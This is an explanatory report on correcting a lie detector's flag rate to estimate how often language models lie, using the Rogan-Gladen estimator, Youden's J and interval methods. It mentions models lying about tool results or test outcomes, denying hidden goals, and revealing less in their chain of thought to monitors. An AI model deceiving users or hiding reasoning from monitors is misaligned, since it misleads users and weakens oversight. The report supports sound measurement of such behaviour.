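# Estimating how often language models lie from an imperfect lie detector

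## What does a detector's flag rate say about how often a model lies?

A lie detector for a language model is any procedure that marks the model's answers as lies or not. Researchers build such detectors to catch individual lies, and AI developers also run them over large samples of conversations to learn how often a model deceives its users. OpenAI did this for the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, a detector flagged about 4.8% of the replies from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking.

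Those two percentages are flag rates, the share of answers that the detector marks as lies. Most readers want to know the prevalence of lying, the share of answers that really are lies. The two can differ by a lot because a detector misses some lies and flags some honest answers. Epidemiologists met the same problem decades ago with imperfect tests for disease. If they know how often a test errs in each direction, they can calculate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. The same arithmetic works for lies, but most of the difficulty in applying it lies in finding out how often the detector makes each kind of error.

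### Lies and mistakes

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional one, that a person lies by telling someone something the speaker believes is false, intending the listener to believe it. Whether the statement is false doesn't matter. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are none. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is lying because he thinks the comrade is somewhere else, even though the comrade is in fact in the cemetery. The definition also excludes misleading truths. For example, someone asked "have you seen your ex this week?" isn't lying if they answer, accurately, that he has been ill for a fortnight and leave out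 last night's date with him.

Definitions of lying differ on whether the speaker must intend to deceive, which Marsili discusses in *Lying and Insincerity* as a separate question from belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, includes this intention in its definition. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) leave it out in *Did you lie?*, as do Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) in *Telling FIBS*, which looks only for "knowing falsehoods". This report also leaves it out, because a model's beliefs are hard enough to establish without having to establish its intentions as well. From here on, a lie is a statement that the model makes while believing it false.

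Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may contain clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output that states it. The model may give the true answer once the researchers remove whatever was pushing it to say otherwise. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to absorb the fact. So a coding assistant that has just read "3 tests failed" and tells its user that all tests passed is lying, while a model that gives the wrong year for a battle because it learned the wrong year has made an honest mistake. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) draws much the same line between lying and hallucination, the usual word for false output that a model produces without any motive to mislead. How much a model knows therefore doesn't determine how often it lies.

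Developers mostly publish figures for something broader than lying. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The examples in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, include lying about what a tool returned, fabricating facts or citations, sounding more confident in the answer than in the reasoning, and claiming to work in the background when no work is going on. Some of these are plainly lies, but an invented citation is a lie only if the model believes the source doesn't exist. Even a perfect detector of deception in OpenAI's sense would therefore have a different flag rate from a perfect detector of lies.

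### Claims, replies and conversations

A rate also needs a unit, because one reply can contain a dozen claims and one conversation a dozen replies. OpenAI has published rates of factual errors, though not of lies, both by claim and by reply, and the results differ considerably. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, but 22.0% of its replies contained at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the error rate fell by 65% by claim and 78% by reply. With a later model, the improvement was larger by claim than by reply. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its full replies were only 18% less likely to contain any error.

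The share of replies that contain a lie depends on how the lies cluster as well as on how many there are, so "the model lies 1% of the time" could describe very different behavior. Suppose that every reply contains eight claims and that 1% of all claims are lies. If the lies fall at random, about 7.7% of replies contain at least one, as do about 55% of ten-reply conversations. If every claim in a lying reply is a lie, only 1% of replies contain one.

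Hollinsworth and colleagues count a reply as containing a knowing falsehood if the model believes at least one statement in it is false. The examples below also count by reply. Some recent figures are per conversation turn, such as the forecasts per 100,000 turns in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

A detector's error rates also apply to a specific unit, such as a reply or a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest replies and its false alarms are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 18% of ten-reply conversations that contain no lies.

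### Three kinds of detector

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell lies from honest answers using a language model's internal activations, which are the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at one token (a word or piece of a word). Hollinsworth and colleagues trained much larger probes, which use six layers and many tokens at once, on 163,016 labelled transcripts. For some probes, researchers first ask the model whether it has just lied, then use the activations at its yes-or-no answer.

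Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads this reasoning and flags suspected deception. The 4.8% and 2.1% above come from such a monitor. It can only detect deception that the reasoning reveals, and newer models may reveal less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

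A large language model (LLM) judge grades what the model wrote or did. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with judges that read a transcript without the model's private reasoning and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A judge like that cannot detect some lies. For example, the same researchers had two models that denied having a certain hidden goal in identical words, but the denial was a lie from only one of them, because the other had no such goal.

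All of these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which an answer gets flagged. Cooney and colleagues had a chain-of-thought monitor rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and flagged anything at 8 or above. For their probes, they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies would be flagged. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. The same detector can therefore give quite different flag rates on the same conversations, depending on a threshold that has nothing to do with the model's honesty.

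### One hundred thousand replies

Suppose 1% of 100,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 2% of the honest replies. These numbers are made up but plausible. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so a low share of lies is a sensible starting point. The detector's average accuracy on lies and honest replies, giving each equal weight, is 0.89. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on the open model GLM 5.1, the best detector reached 0.91, excluding one that read the model's reasoning.

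| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest replies | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Honest replies here include honest mistakes. The standard terms are all ratios of numbers in the table:

- **Prevalence (π)** is the true share of lies: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
- **Flag rate (p)** is the share of replies with a flag: 2,780 out of 100,000, or 2.78%. Epidemiologists call it apparent prevalence.
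- **Sensitivity (Se)** is the share of lies that the detector flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 0.80. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- **Specificity (Sp)** is the share of honest replies that it leaves alone: 97,020 out of 99,000, or 0.98. The remaining 2% is the false positive rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged replies that are lies: 800 out of 2,780, or about 29%.

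So 71% of the replies the detector flags are honest, even though it is right about 98% of honest replies. Honest replies outnumber lies by 99 to 1, so the 2% of honest replies it wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of lies it catches.

The flag rate follows from the "Flagged" column, which has two entries. Lies make up a share π of all replies and the detector flags a share Se of them, which contributes π·Se. Honest replies make up 1 − π, and the detector flags a share 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

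p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

With the numbers above, that is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0080 + 0.0198 = 0.0278. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the same equation for medical tests. Collecting the terms in π turns it into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1)

For this detector, p = 0.02 + 0.78π. A model that never lied would still have a flag rate of 2%, and one that always lied would have a flag rate of 80%.

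| True share of lies | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.08% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.78% | 29% |
| 5% | 5.90% | 68% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 80% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 98% |

The flag rate overstates the lie rate when lies are rare, because false alarms outnumber missed lies, and understates it when lies are common. The two rates are equal when the lie rate is π = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 0.02/0.22, or about 9.1%, here. At that rate, the detector misses 1,818 lies in 100,000 replies and wrongly flags 1,818 honest ones. The flag rate is right only because these errors happen to cancel, and a fifth of the flags are still wrong.

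The flag rate can also understate the relative difference between models. If a new model lies 0.5% of the time and the old one lied 1% of the time, the flag rate falls from 2.78% to 2.39%, which looks like a 14% improvement even though the new model lies half as often.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the condition is rare. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Taking the test's sensitivity as 0.941 and its specificity as 0.969, they estimate the true prevalence at 2.4%. The sample is small and the estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, about seven of the twelve positive results were false.

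Precision varies more than anything else in the table above, from 0% to 98%, though the detector is the same in every row. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are lies, so it depends on how common lies are. Sensitivity depends only on lies and specificity only on honest replies, so neither changes with the mix of the two. This is why Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. OpenAI estimated 81% precision and 84% recall for its monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The 81% applies to real use only if deception is about as common there as in that dataset.

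### Why a weak detector can still measure a rate

Because 71% of flags are wrong, a flag alone doesn't justify accusing a model of lying in a particular reply. Estimating a rate, though, doesn't require knowing which flags are wrong, only how many wrong flags to expect, and that number is very predictable over a large sample. If none of the 100,000 replies were lies, the detector would flag about 2,000 of them, give or take 44 (one standard deviation, if false alarms are independent). It flagged 2,780. The surplus of 780 is far more than chance would explain, and dividing it by 0.78, the slope of the line, gives the 1,000 lies. This is essentially the correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

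A much worse detector can also be used to estimate the lie rate, but it needs a larger sample when lies are rare. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60 and 10% of 100,000 replies are lies. Only one in seven flags is correct, but the detector flags 42,000 replies, compared with 40,000 if none were lies, and chance alone typically shifts the count by only about 155. If 1% of replies are lies, the difference falls to 200, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

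The method fails completely only when the detector flags lies and honest replies at the same rate (Se = 1 − Sp), because the flag rate then stays the same however often the model lies. A detector that does worse than chance is still usable. Edwards and colleagues point out that the arithmetic for a medical test works just as well when a positive result makes the disease less likely, provided the error rates are known.

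That proviso matters a lot when lies are rare. The surplus of 780 flags was measured against the 2,000 expected from a model that never lies, and that figure assumes a specificity of exactly 98%. If the detector's specificity on these conversations had been 97.22%, such a model would have produced the same 2,780 flags.

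## How is the flag rate corrected when the error rates are known?

The equation p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1) gives the flag rate for any share of lies. To go the other way, from flags to lies, subtract 1 − Sp from both sides and divide by Se + Sp − 1:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running example, the detector flags 2.78% of replies, so the formula gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

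The numerator subtracts the flags that a model would get if it never lied. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder, because the detector misses some lies. In the earlier example, subtracting 2,000 from the 2,780 flags and dividing by 0.78 gave 1,000 lies. The detector actually raised 1,980 false alarms and catches 80% of lies, but subtracting slightly too much is offset by dividing by 0.78 instead of 0.80. Each lie replaces an honest reply that had a 2% chance of being flagged anyway, so it adds only 0.78 flags to the expected total.

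If the error rates are exactly right, the estimate is also unbiased, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The estimate from any one sample will be somewhat off, but over many samples the estimates average out to the true share. Exact error rates are hard to get. In medicine, the manufacturer of a test sometimes states them, and Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take such figures as given in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*. Everything below also takes the lie detector's error rates as given.

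### A correction from medical screening

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Health researchers commonly used screening tests to estimate prevalence, and Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive results was "a bad estimate" and explained how to adjust it. They also discussed how to judge the quality of a screening test and what a procedure must do to count as a test. As Edwards and colleagues summarize it, the procedure must give positive results more often for people with the disease than for people without it, so that a positive result makes disease more likely.

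They weren't the first to do so. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, credit them with popularizing the method, and Ge and colleagues cite Levy and Kass's 1970 paper on screening for bacteria in urine for the same estimator. Gastwirth (1987), in *The Statistical Precision of Medical Screening Procedures*, applied the underlying model to tests for AIDS antibodies and to polygraph tests, which employers were then using to screen job applicants.

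Researchers have only recently applied the formula to language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says that this kind of correction has been used mainly in medicine, while work on AI has more often combined a judge's output with a small set of human labels.

### What Youden's J does

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. (The philosopher C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884 for rating predictions.) J is the share of lies flagged minus the share of honest replies flagged, here 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags lies and honest replies equally often, in which case the correction would divide by zero.

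The formula still works for a detector that does worse than chance, which has a negative J. Suppose a detector flags 30% of lies and 50% of honest replies, so that J is −0.20. If 10% of replies are lies, it flags 48% of all replies, and (0.48 − 0.50) / −0.20 gives back the 10%. More lying means fewer flags, but knowing the error rates lets us correct for that. Reversing every flag would give a better-than-chance detector with a J of +0.20. Edwards and colleagues checked the formula for true prevalences from 10% to 90% and for sensitivities and specificities from 0 to 1, and it failed only where J was exactly zero.

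A small J does have a cost, which is noise. The flag rate in a sample of n replies has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by J to get the lie rate also divides the sampling error by J, so the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p) / (n·J²)

The table applies this to five detectors, each run on 100,000 replies of which 1% are lies. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, in percentage points.

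| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Flag rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.60% | 0.049 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 2.78% | 0.067 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 20.78% | 0.164 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40.20% | 0.775 |

The detector in the running example estimates the 1% to within about 0.07 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. The detector with 0.60 for both rates has a standard error nearly as large as the 1% itself, and would need about 13.5 million replies to reach the same precision.

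Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that J is the right criterion for choosing a judge to compare how often models do something. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled, so it ranks judges in the same order. This criterion makes sense because a true difference of one percentage point between two models becomes a difference of J percentage points between their flag rates, so a higher J preserves more of the true difference.

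When lies are rare, though, J alone doesn't determine how precise the estimate is. Two detectors in the table have a J of 0.78, but one has a standard error about two and a half times the other's because it raises ten times as many false alarms. The detector that misses half of all lies gives a more precise estimate than both, even though its J is much lower. Someone who only wants to know the rate may therefore do better with a high threshold that misses many lies, as long as it almost eliminates false alarms, though such a threshold would be a poor choice for catching individual lies.

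### Estimates below zero or above one

The flag rate should fall between 1 − Sp and Se, which are 2% and 80% in the running example. The formula gives a negative share of lies if the flag rate is below this range, and a share over 100% if it is above. Negative estimates are the more likely of the two in practice because lies are usually rare.

Some negative estimates are due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 replies containing ten lies, the detector should flag about 28, but roughly one such sample in thirty will have fewer than 20 flags and so give a negative estimate. If the model never lies, the estimate will often be slightly negative, because nearly half of all samples will fall below zero regardless of sample size.

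In a large sample, a clearly negative estimate means that the assumed error rates are wrong. Suppose the detector is assumed to have a false positive rate of 2%, but it flags only 1,500 of 100,000 replies. At that rate, a model that never lied should get about 2,000 flags, with a standard deviation of 44. A shortfall of 500 is far too large to be chance, so the false positive rate on those replies can't be 2%. Edwards and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the validation data don't carry over to the population under study, and advise researchers to discard any combination of error rates incompatible with the observed flag rate.

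This gives an upper limit on the false positive rate without labels. If a detector does better than chance, its false positive rate can't exceed its flag rate, apart from sampling error. OpenAI's monitor flagged about 2.1% of replies from gpt-5-thinking, so it wrongly flagged at most about 2.1% of the non-deceptive ones. The limit doesn't determine how many of the flags were right, and it is compatible with no deception at all.

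It isn't always clear which explanation applies. In a study that Rosin and colleagues reanalyzed, researchers tested 2,973 people without symptoms in North Carolina for coronavirus antibodies between April and June 2020. Only 24 of them, or 0.81%, tested positive. But the test had also given positive results for 1.08% of 277 blood samples from before the pandemic, which presumably contained no such antibodies. The formula gives about −0.28%, and Rosin and colleagues report 0%. If the false positive rate really was 1.08%, the researchers should have seen about 32 false positives, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so 24 positives is low but not very surprising. The 1.08% is also uncertain, because it comes from only three positive samples. With two false positives instead of three, the estimate would have been just above zero.

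Reporting zero in place of a negative number is common, including among AI researchers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to classify pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. It sets the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the flag rate is below the classifier's false positive rate of 3.2%.

Setting negative estimates to zero makes the estimates too high on average, even though no model can lie in fewer than 0% of its replies, because it shrinks the largest underestimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged. Ge and colleagues simulated drawing samples of ten from a population of 100 people, ten of whom were ill. With a test of sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, the estimates averaged 11.4% instead of 10%. With sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.85, they averaged 13.7%. With samples of 50, the averages fell to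 10.1% and 10.4%. Rosin and colleagues found a similar upward bias in their simulations when prevalence was 5% or less and specificity 95% or less. When they allowed negative estimates, the bias was below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario.

A developer who breaks results down by topic could easily run into this problem. Suppose a model never lies, and its 100,000 replies are divided into 100 topics of 1,000 replies each. If the developer corrects each topic separately, replaces negative estimates with zero and then averages, the model will appear to lie in about 0.2% of its replies. Averaging before replacing negative estimates with zero avoids most of this error.

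### Specificity matters most when lies are rare

The correction is much more sensitive to one error rate than to the other. Here the flag rate stays at 2.78% and only the assumed error rates change:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated share of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00% |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.15% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.89% |
| 0.80 | 0.985 | 1.63% |
| 0.80 | 0.975 | 0.36% |
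| 0.80 | 0.97 | −0.29% |

Changing the sensitivity by ten percentage points moves the estimate by at most 0.15 points, but changing the specificity by half a point moves it by more than 0.6. Lowering the specificity by a full point makes the estimate negative.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula that explains the pattern. Write Se′, Sp′ and J′ for the values that a researcher assumes, and Se and Sp for the true ones. In a large sample, the error in the estimate is then

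[π(Se − Se′) − (1 − π)(Sp − Sp′)] / J′

A mistake about sensitivity shifts the corrected rate in proportion to the share of replies that are lies, and a mistake about specificity shifts it in proportion to the share that are honest. When 1% of replies are lies, a mistake about specificity therefore shifts the corrected rate 99 times as much as an equal mistake about sensitivity. The reverse is true when the detector is looking for something common. For example, Fiedler's judges mark exam answers as correct or incorrect. If a model gets most answers right, a mistake about how often the judge recognizes correct answers matters more than an equal mistake about how often it recognizes incorrect ones.

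Even a detector that catches every lie can give the wrong rate if it also flags some honest statements. Rosin and colleagues cite Sempos and Tian's example of an antibody test that detects every true case and has a specificity of 99%. If 1% of people have antibodies, nearly 2% will test positive.

Specificity matters more than sensitivity, and it is also easier to measure, because honest replies are much easier to find than lies. But the replies used to measure it must actually be honest. Suppose researchers measure the false positive rate by running the detector on ordinary conversations and assuming that none contain lies. If 1% of the replies are in fact lies, they will measure a false positive rate of 2.78% instead of 2%. When they then correct the flag rate for similar conversations, they will conclude that the model never lies, because the validation set contains the same share of lies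 as the conversations they are studying.

### Comparing two models

Often the question is whether a new model lies less than an old one. If the detector has the same error rates for both, the expected false alarms cancel when one flag rate is subtracted from the other. Fiedler shows that the difference in lie rates is then the difference in flag rates divided by J.

Suppose the old model lies in 2% of replies and the new one in 1%. The detector flags 3.56% of the old model's replies and 2.78% of the new one's. Dividing the difference of 0.78 points by 0.78, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, gives the true difference of one point. The ratio of the flag rates is only 1.28 instead of 2, because both rates include about two points of false alarms.

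Correcting each flag rate before taking the ratio fixes this, but only if the assumed specificity is right. The table varies that specificity while holding the two flag rates and the sensitivity of 0.80 constant.

| Assumed specificity | New model | Old model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.36% | 1.37% | 1.01 points | 3.8 |
| 0.98 | 1.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 points | 2.0 |
| 0.985 | 1.63% | 2.62% | 0.99 points | 1.6 |

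Changing the assumed specificity hardly affects the estimated difference, but the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 3.8. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.70 instead of 0.80 raises the estimated difference to 1.15 points but leaves the ratio at exactly 2, because both corrected rates are divided by J, which cancels. So a claim that a new model lies "one percentage point less" depends mostly on the assumed sensitivity, while "half as often" depends entirely on the assumed specificity.

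If a monitor does better than chance and has the same error rates for two models, the raw flag rates understate the difference between them, even when the error rates are unknown. OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On those assumptions, the share of deceptive replies fell by at least 2.7 percentage points, since J can't be more than 1. In relative terms it fell by at least 56%, and by 71% if the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies.

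Sampling error also affects comparisons, so Fiedler recommends testing both models on the same inputs and analyzing the results in pairs. If a prompt tends to cause a false alarm whichever model answers it, the false alarms cancel when one model's flag rate is subtracted from the other's. In the example above, with 100,000 replies from each model, the standard error of the difference is only 0.10 points even without pairing, so pairing would matter more in smaller tests.

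All of these comparisons rely on the detector making errors at the same rate on both models. Fiedler finds that the corrected difference can have the wrong sign if the error rates differ.

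## How much does uncertainty about the error rates matter?

Researchers usually measure a detector's error rates on a validation set, which contains replies they already know to be lies or honest. Suppose the set has 1,000 honest replies and 200 lies, and the detector flags 20 of the honest replies and 160 of the lies. That gives the specificity of 0.98 and sensitivity of 0.80 in the running example, but the count of 20 is partly due to chance. A detector that flags 2% of honest replies in the long run will flag 20 in 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If it had flagged 15 instead, the measured specificity would have been half a percentage point higher, and the estimated lie rate would have been 1.63% instead of 1%. If it had flagged 25, the specificity would have been half a point lower and the estimate 0.36%.

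All of this can happen even when the detector behaves the same way in real use as on the validation set, as the calculations below assume. Error rates that change between the two are a separate and often worse problem.

### Adding up the uncertainty

The standard tool for combining these uncertainties is the delta method, which treats the correction formula as a straight line for small errors. Measuring the flag rate too high by ε raises the estimated lie rate by ε/J. As in Fiedler's formula, the same error in specificity raises it by (1 − π)ε/J, and in sensitivity lowers it by πε/J. The three measurements come from separate samples, so their errors are independent and the variances add. With n replies from real use, H labelled honest replies and L labelled lies, the formula that Lee and colleagues derive for LLM judges becomes

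Var(π̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/H + π²·Se(1 − Se)/L ] / J²

where π̂ is the estimated lie rate. The running example gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Source of uncertainty | Sample | Standard error | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 100,000 replies | 0.067 | 1.4% |
| Specificity | 1,000 honest replies | 0.562 | 98.2% |
| Sensitivity | 200 lies | 0.036 | 0.4% |
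| All three | | 0.567 | 100% |

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it is 1% ± 1.1 points, or −0.1% to 2.1%. After labelling 1,200 replies and running the detector on 100,000 more, the researchers still can't tell whether the model lies in 2% of its replies or never lies.

Even with equal numbers of labelled lies and honest replies, specificity would contribute about 1,200 times as much variance as sensitivity, because (1 − π)² is 0.98 here and π² is 0.0001.

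Running the detector on more conversations barely helps. Ten million replies would narrow the interval from ±1.11 points to ±1.10, and cutting the sample to 10,000 would widen it only to ±1.18. A developer with millions of conversations can therefore measure the flag rate almost exactly and still have only a rough estimate of the lie rate.

Uncertainty about the error rates is easy to miss because some tools leave the validation set out of the calculation. An online prevalence calculator from Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, computes confidence limits as if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. In the running example, that assumption gives an interval of about 0.87% to 1.13%. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, with a new validation set each time, intervals of that width would contain the true rate less than one time in five.

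### How many honest replies it takes

The table gives the half-width, in percentage points, of a 95% interval when 1% of replies are lies, counting only the uncertainty from specificity. It includes the high-threshold detector from the previous section, which misses half of all lies but flags only one honest reply in a thousand.

| Labelled honest replies | Se 0.80, Sp 0.98 | Se 0.50, Sp 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
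| 1,000 | ±1.10 | ±0.39 |
| 10,000 | ±0.35 | ±0.12 |
| 100,000 | ±0.11 | ±0.04 |

Getting to ±0.1 points takes more than 120,000 labelled honest replies with the first detector and about 15,000 with the second. The ±0.39 is rough because a validation set of 1,000 would contain about one false alarm. A high threshold therefore reduces the sampling error in the flag rate and also requires much less labelling.

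The number of labels needed grows quickly as lies become rarer. Suppose the researchers want the half-width to be half the lie rate, for example 1% ± 0.5 percentage points. The detector in the running example needs about 4,900 labeled honest replies for that. If the model lies in 0.1% of its replies, the same relative precision requires about 490,000, because the lie rate is ten times smaller but the uncertainty about false alarms from a given number of labels stays the same.

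More labels also don't help if some of the replies labeled honest are really lies. If 0.1% of them are, the estimated lie rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, no matter how many replies are labeled.

Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos studied the same planning problem in epidemiology and found that the sample size a survey needs can depend very heavily on how well the error rates are known beforehand.

### Better intervals

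The delta method has two weaknesses when lies are rare. Its intervals can extend below zero, as in the example, and it fails when the validation set has no false alarms. If a detector flags none of 1,000 honest replies, the measured specificity is 1, so the specificity term in the formula is zero and the interval ignores the largest source of uncertainty. But a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of honest replies would flag none of 1,000 about 5% of the time.

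Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a simple fix in 2014. Before applying the formula, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each part of the validation set. In the running example, the specificity becomes 981/1,002 instead of 980/1,000 and the sensitivity 161/202 instead of 160/200. They also add about two flagged and two unflagged replies to the main sample, shift the center of the interval slightly, and cut off any part of it below 0% or above 100%. The resulting interval is 0% to 2.0%, close to the delta-method interval. The adjustment matters more when the validation set is small or the detector made no errors on it.

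The bootstrap uses repeated resampling instead of a formula to calculate the interval. Each repetition draws 100,000 replies from the original 100,000 with replacement, so some replies appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the 1,000 honest replies and the 200 lies in the same way, then recalculates the corrected rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Fiedler uses this method throughout because it also works for differences and percentage changes between models, and recommends resampling whatever unit the evaluation sampled. For lie detection, that could mean drawing whole conversations, since replies in the same conversation are not independent.

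The bootstrap has the same problem with a perfect validation score, because a sample with no false alarms can only produce resamples with no false alarms. It also has trouble with weak detectors, because some resamples will by chance give a J of zero or less. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI-designed drug candidates, recommends the bootstrap for this correction but advises against simply discarding those resamples. They are a sign that the data may not determine the corrected figure at all.

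The Bayesian approach treats the lie rate, sensitivity and specificity as unknowns. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for each, such as one that makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each combination of values is then weighted by how probable the observed counts would be if that combination were true. Adding up the weights for each possible lie rate gives its posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the total weight. The interval can't extend below zero, because the prior gives negative lie rates no weight. The analyst can also include other knowledge in the prior, such as evidence about similar detectors, but the answer then depends partly on the analyst's judgment.

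A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and the percentage it actually achieves is called its coverage. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested the coverage of six methods by simulating 1,000 data sets for each of 1,000 combinations of true prevalence, error rates and sample sizes. The Bayesian and Lang–Reiczigel intervals had coverage close to 95%. Each of the four older methods fell short in at least three-quarters of the combinations. Three of them treat the error rates as known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for uncertainty about the error rates but relies on a normal approximation.

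Few of those simulations resemble the problem of rare lies, because Flor and colleagues drew the true prevalence evenly from 0% to 100%. Hársfalvi and Reiczigel (2023), in *Profil-likelihood konfidenciaintervallum alkalmazása betegség prevalenciájára, ha a diagnosztikai teszt hibával terhelt*, ran a more relevant test, with 5,625 settings and prevalences as low as 0.5%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval's coverage fell below 94% in only 12 of those settings. Hársfalvi and Reiczigel also reran Flor and colleagues' 1,000 combinations with more simulations of each, and the Bayesian interval did somewhat worse than the original study suggests. Its coverage was below 93% in 7.7% of the combinations, and its lowest coverage was 88.4%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval's coverage was below 93% in 0.1% of the combinations, and its lowest was 92.6%.

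The same paper proposes a replacement for the interval that did well, which Reiczigel helped to invent. The new interval includes every prevalence that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, when the error rates are set to the values that make that prevalence fit best. Its coverage is about the same, and at a prevalence of 2% it is about 8% shorter on average. Either interval looks like a sensible default when lies are rare, and the choice between them matters far less than whether the calculation includes the validation set.

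### When the correction makes things worse

The corrected rate is right on average, or nearly so, but it varies more than the raw flag rate. Matthias Greiner showed in a 2003 conference paper, which Fiedler cites, that the corrected rate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw rate. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. The correction therefore helps only if it reduces the squared bias by more than it increases the variance.

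In the running example, the raw flag rate is 1.78 points too high and has almost no sampling error. The corrected rate has a standard error of 0.57 points, so it is clearly better. But this depends on having estimated the specificity from 1,000 honest replies. With only about 100, the standard error would rise to roughly 1.78 points, and the corrected rate would be no better than the raw flag rate. With fewer, it would usually be worse.

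The raw rate is also more accurate than the corrected rate when the true lie rate is near 9.1%, where missed lies and false alarms cancel. The raw rate's standard error there is 0.09 percentage points, and correcting it with the same validation set of 1,200 replies raises the standard error to 0.62. This isn't much use in practice, because researchers would already have to know the lie rate to tell that it was near 9.1%.

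Estimating the error rates adds some bias, because the correction divides by the measured J. Lee and colleagues show that this bias is rarely the main concern. With a validation set split evenly between the classes, the corrected rate has less bias than the raw one after about three labels if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and after about 30 if both are 0.60. Reducing the variance takes many more labels.

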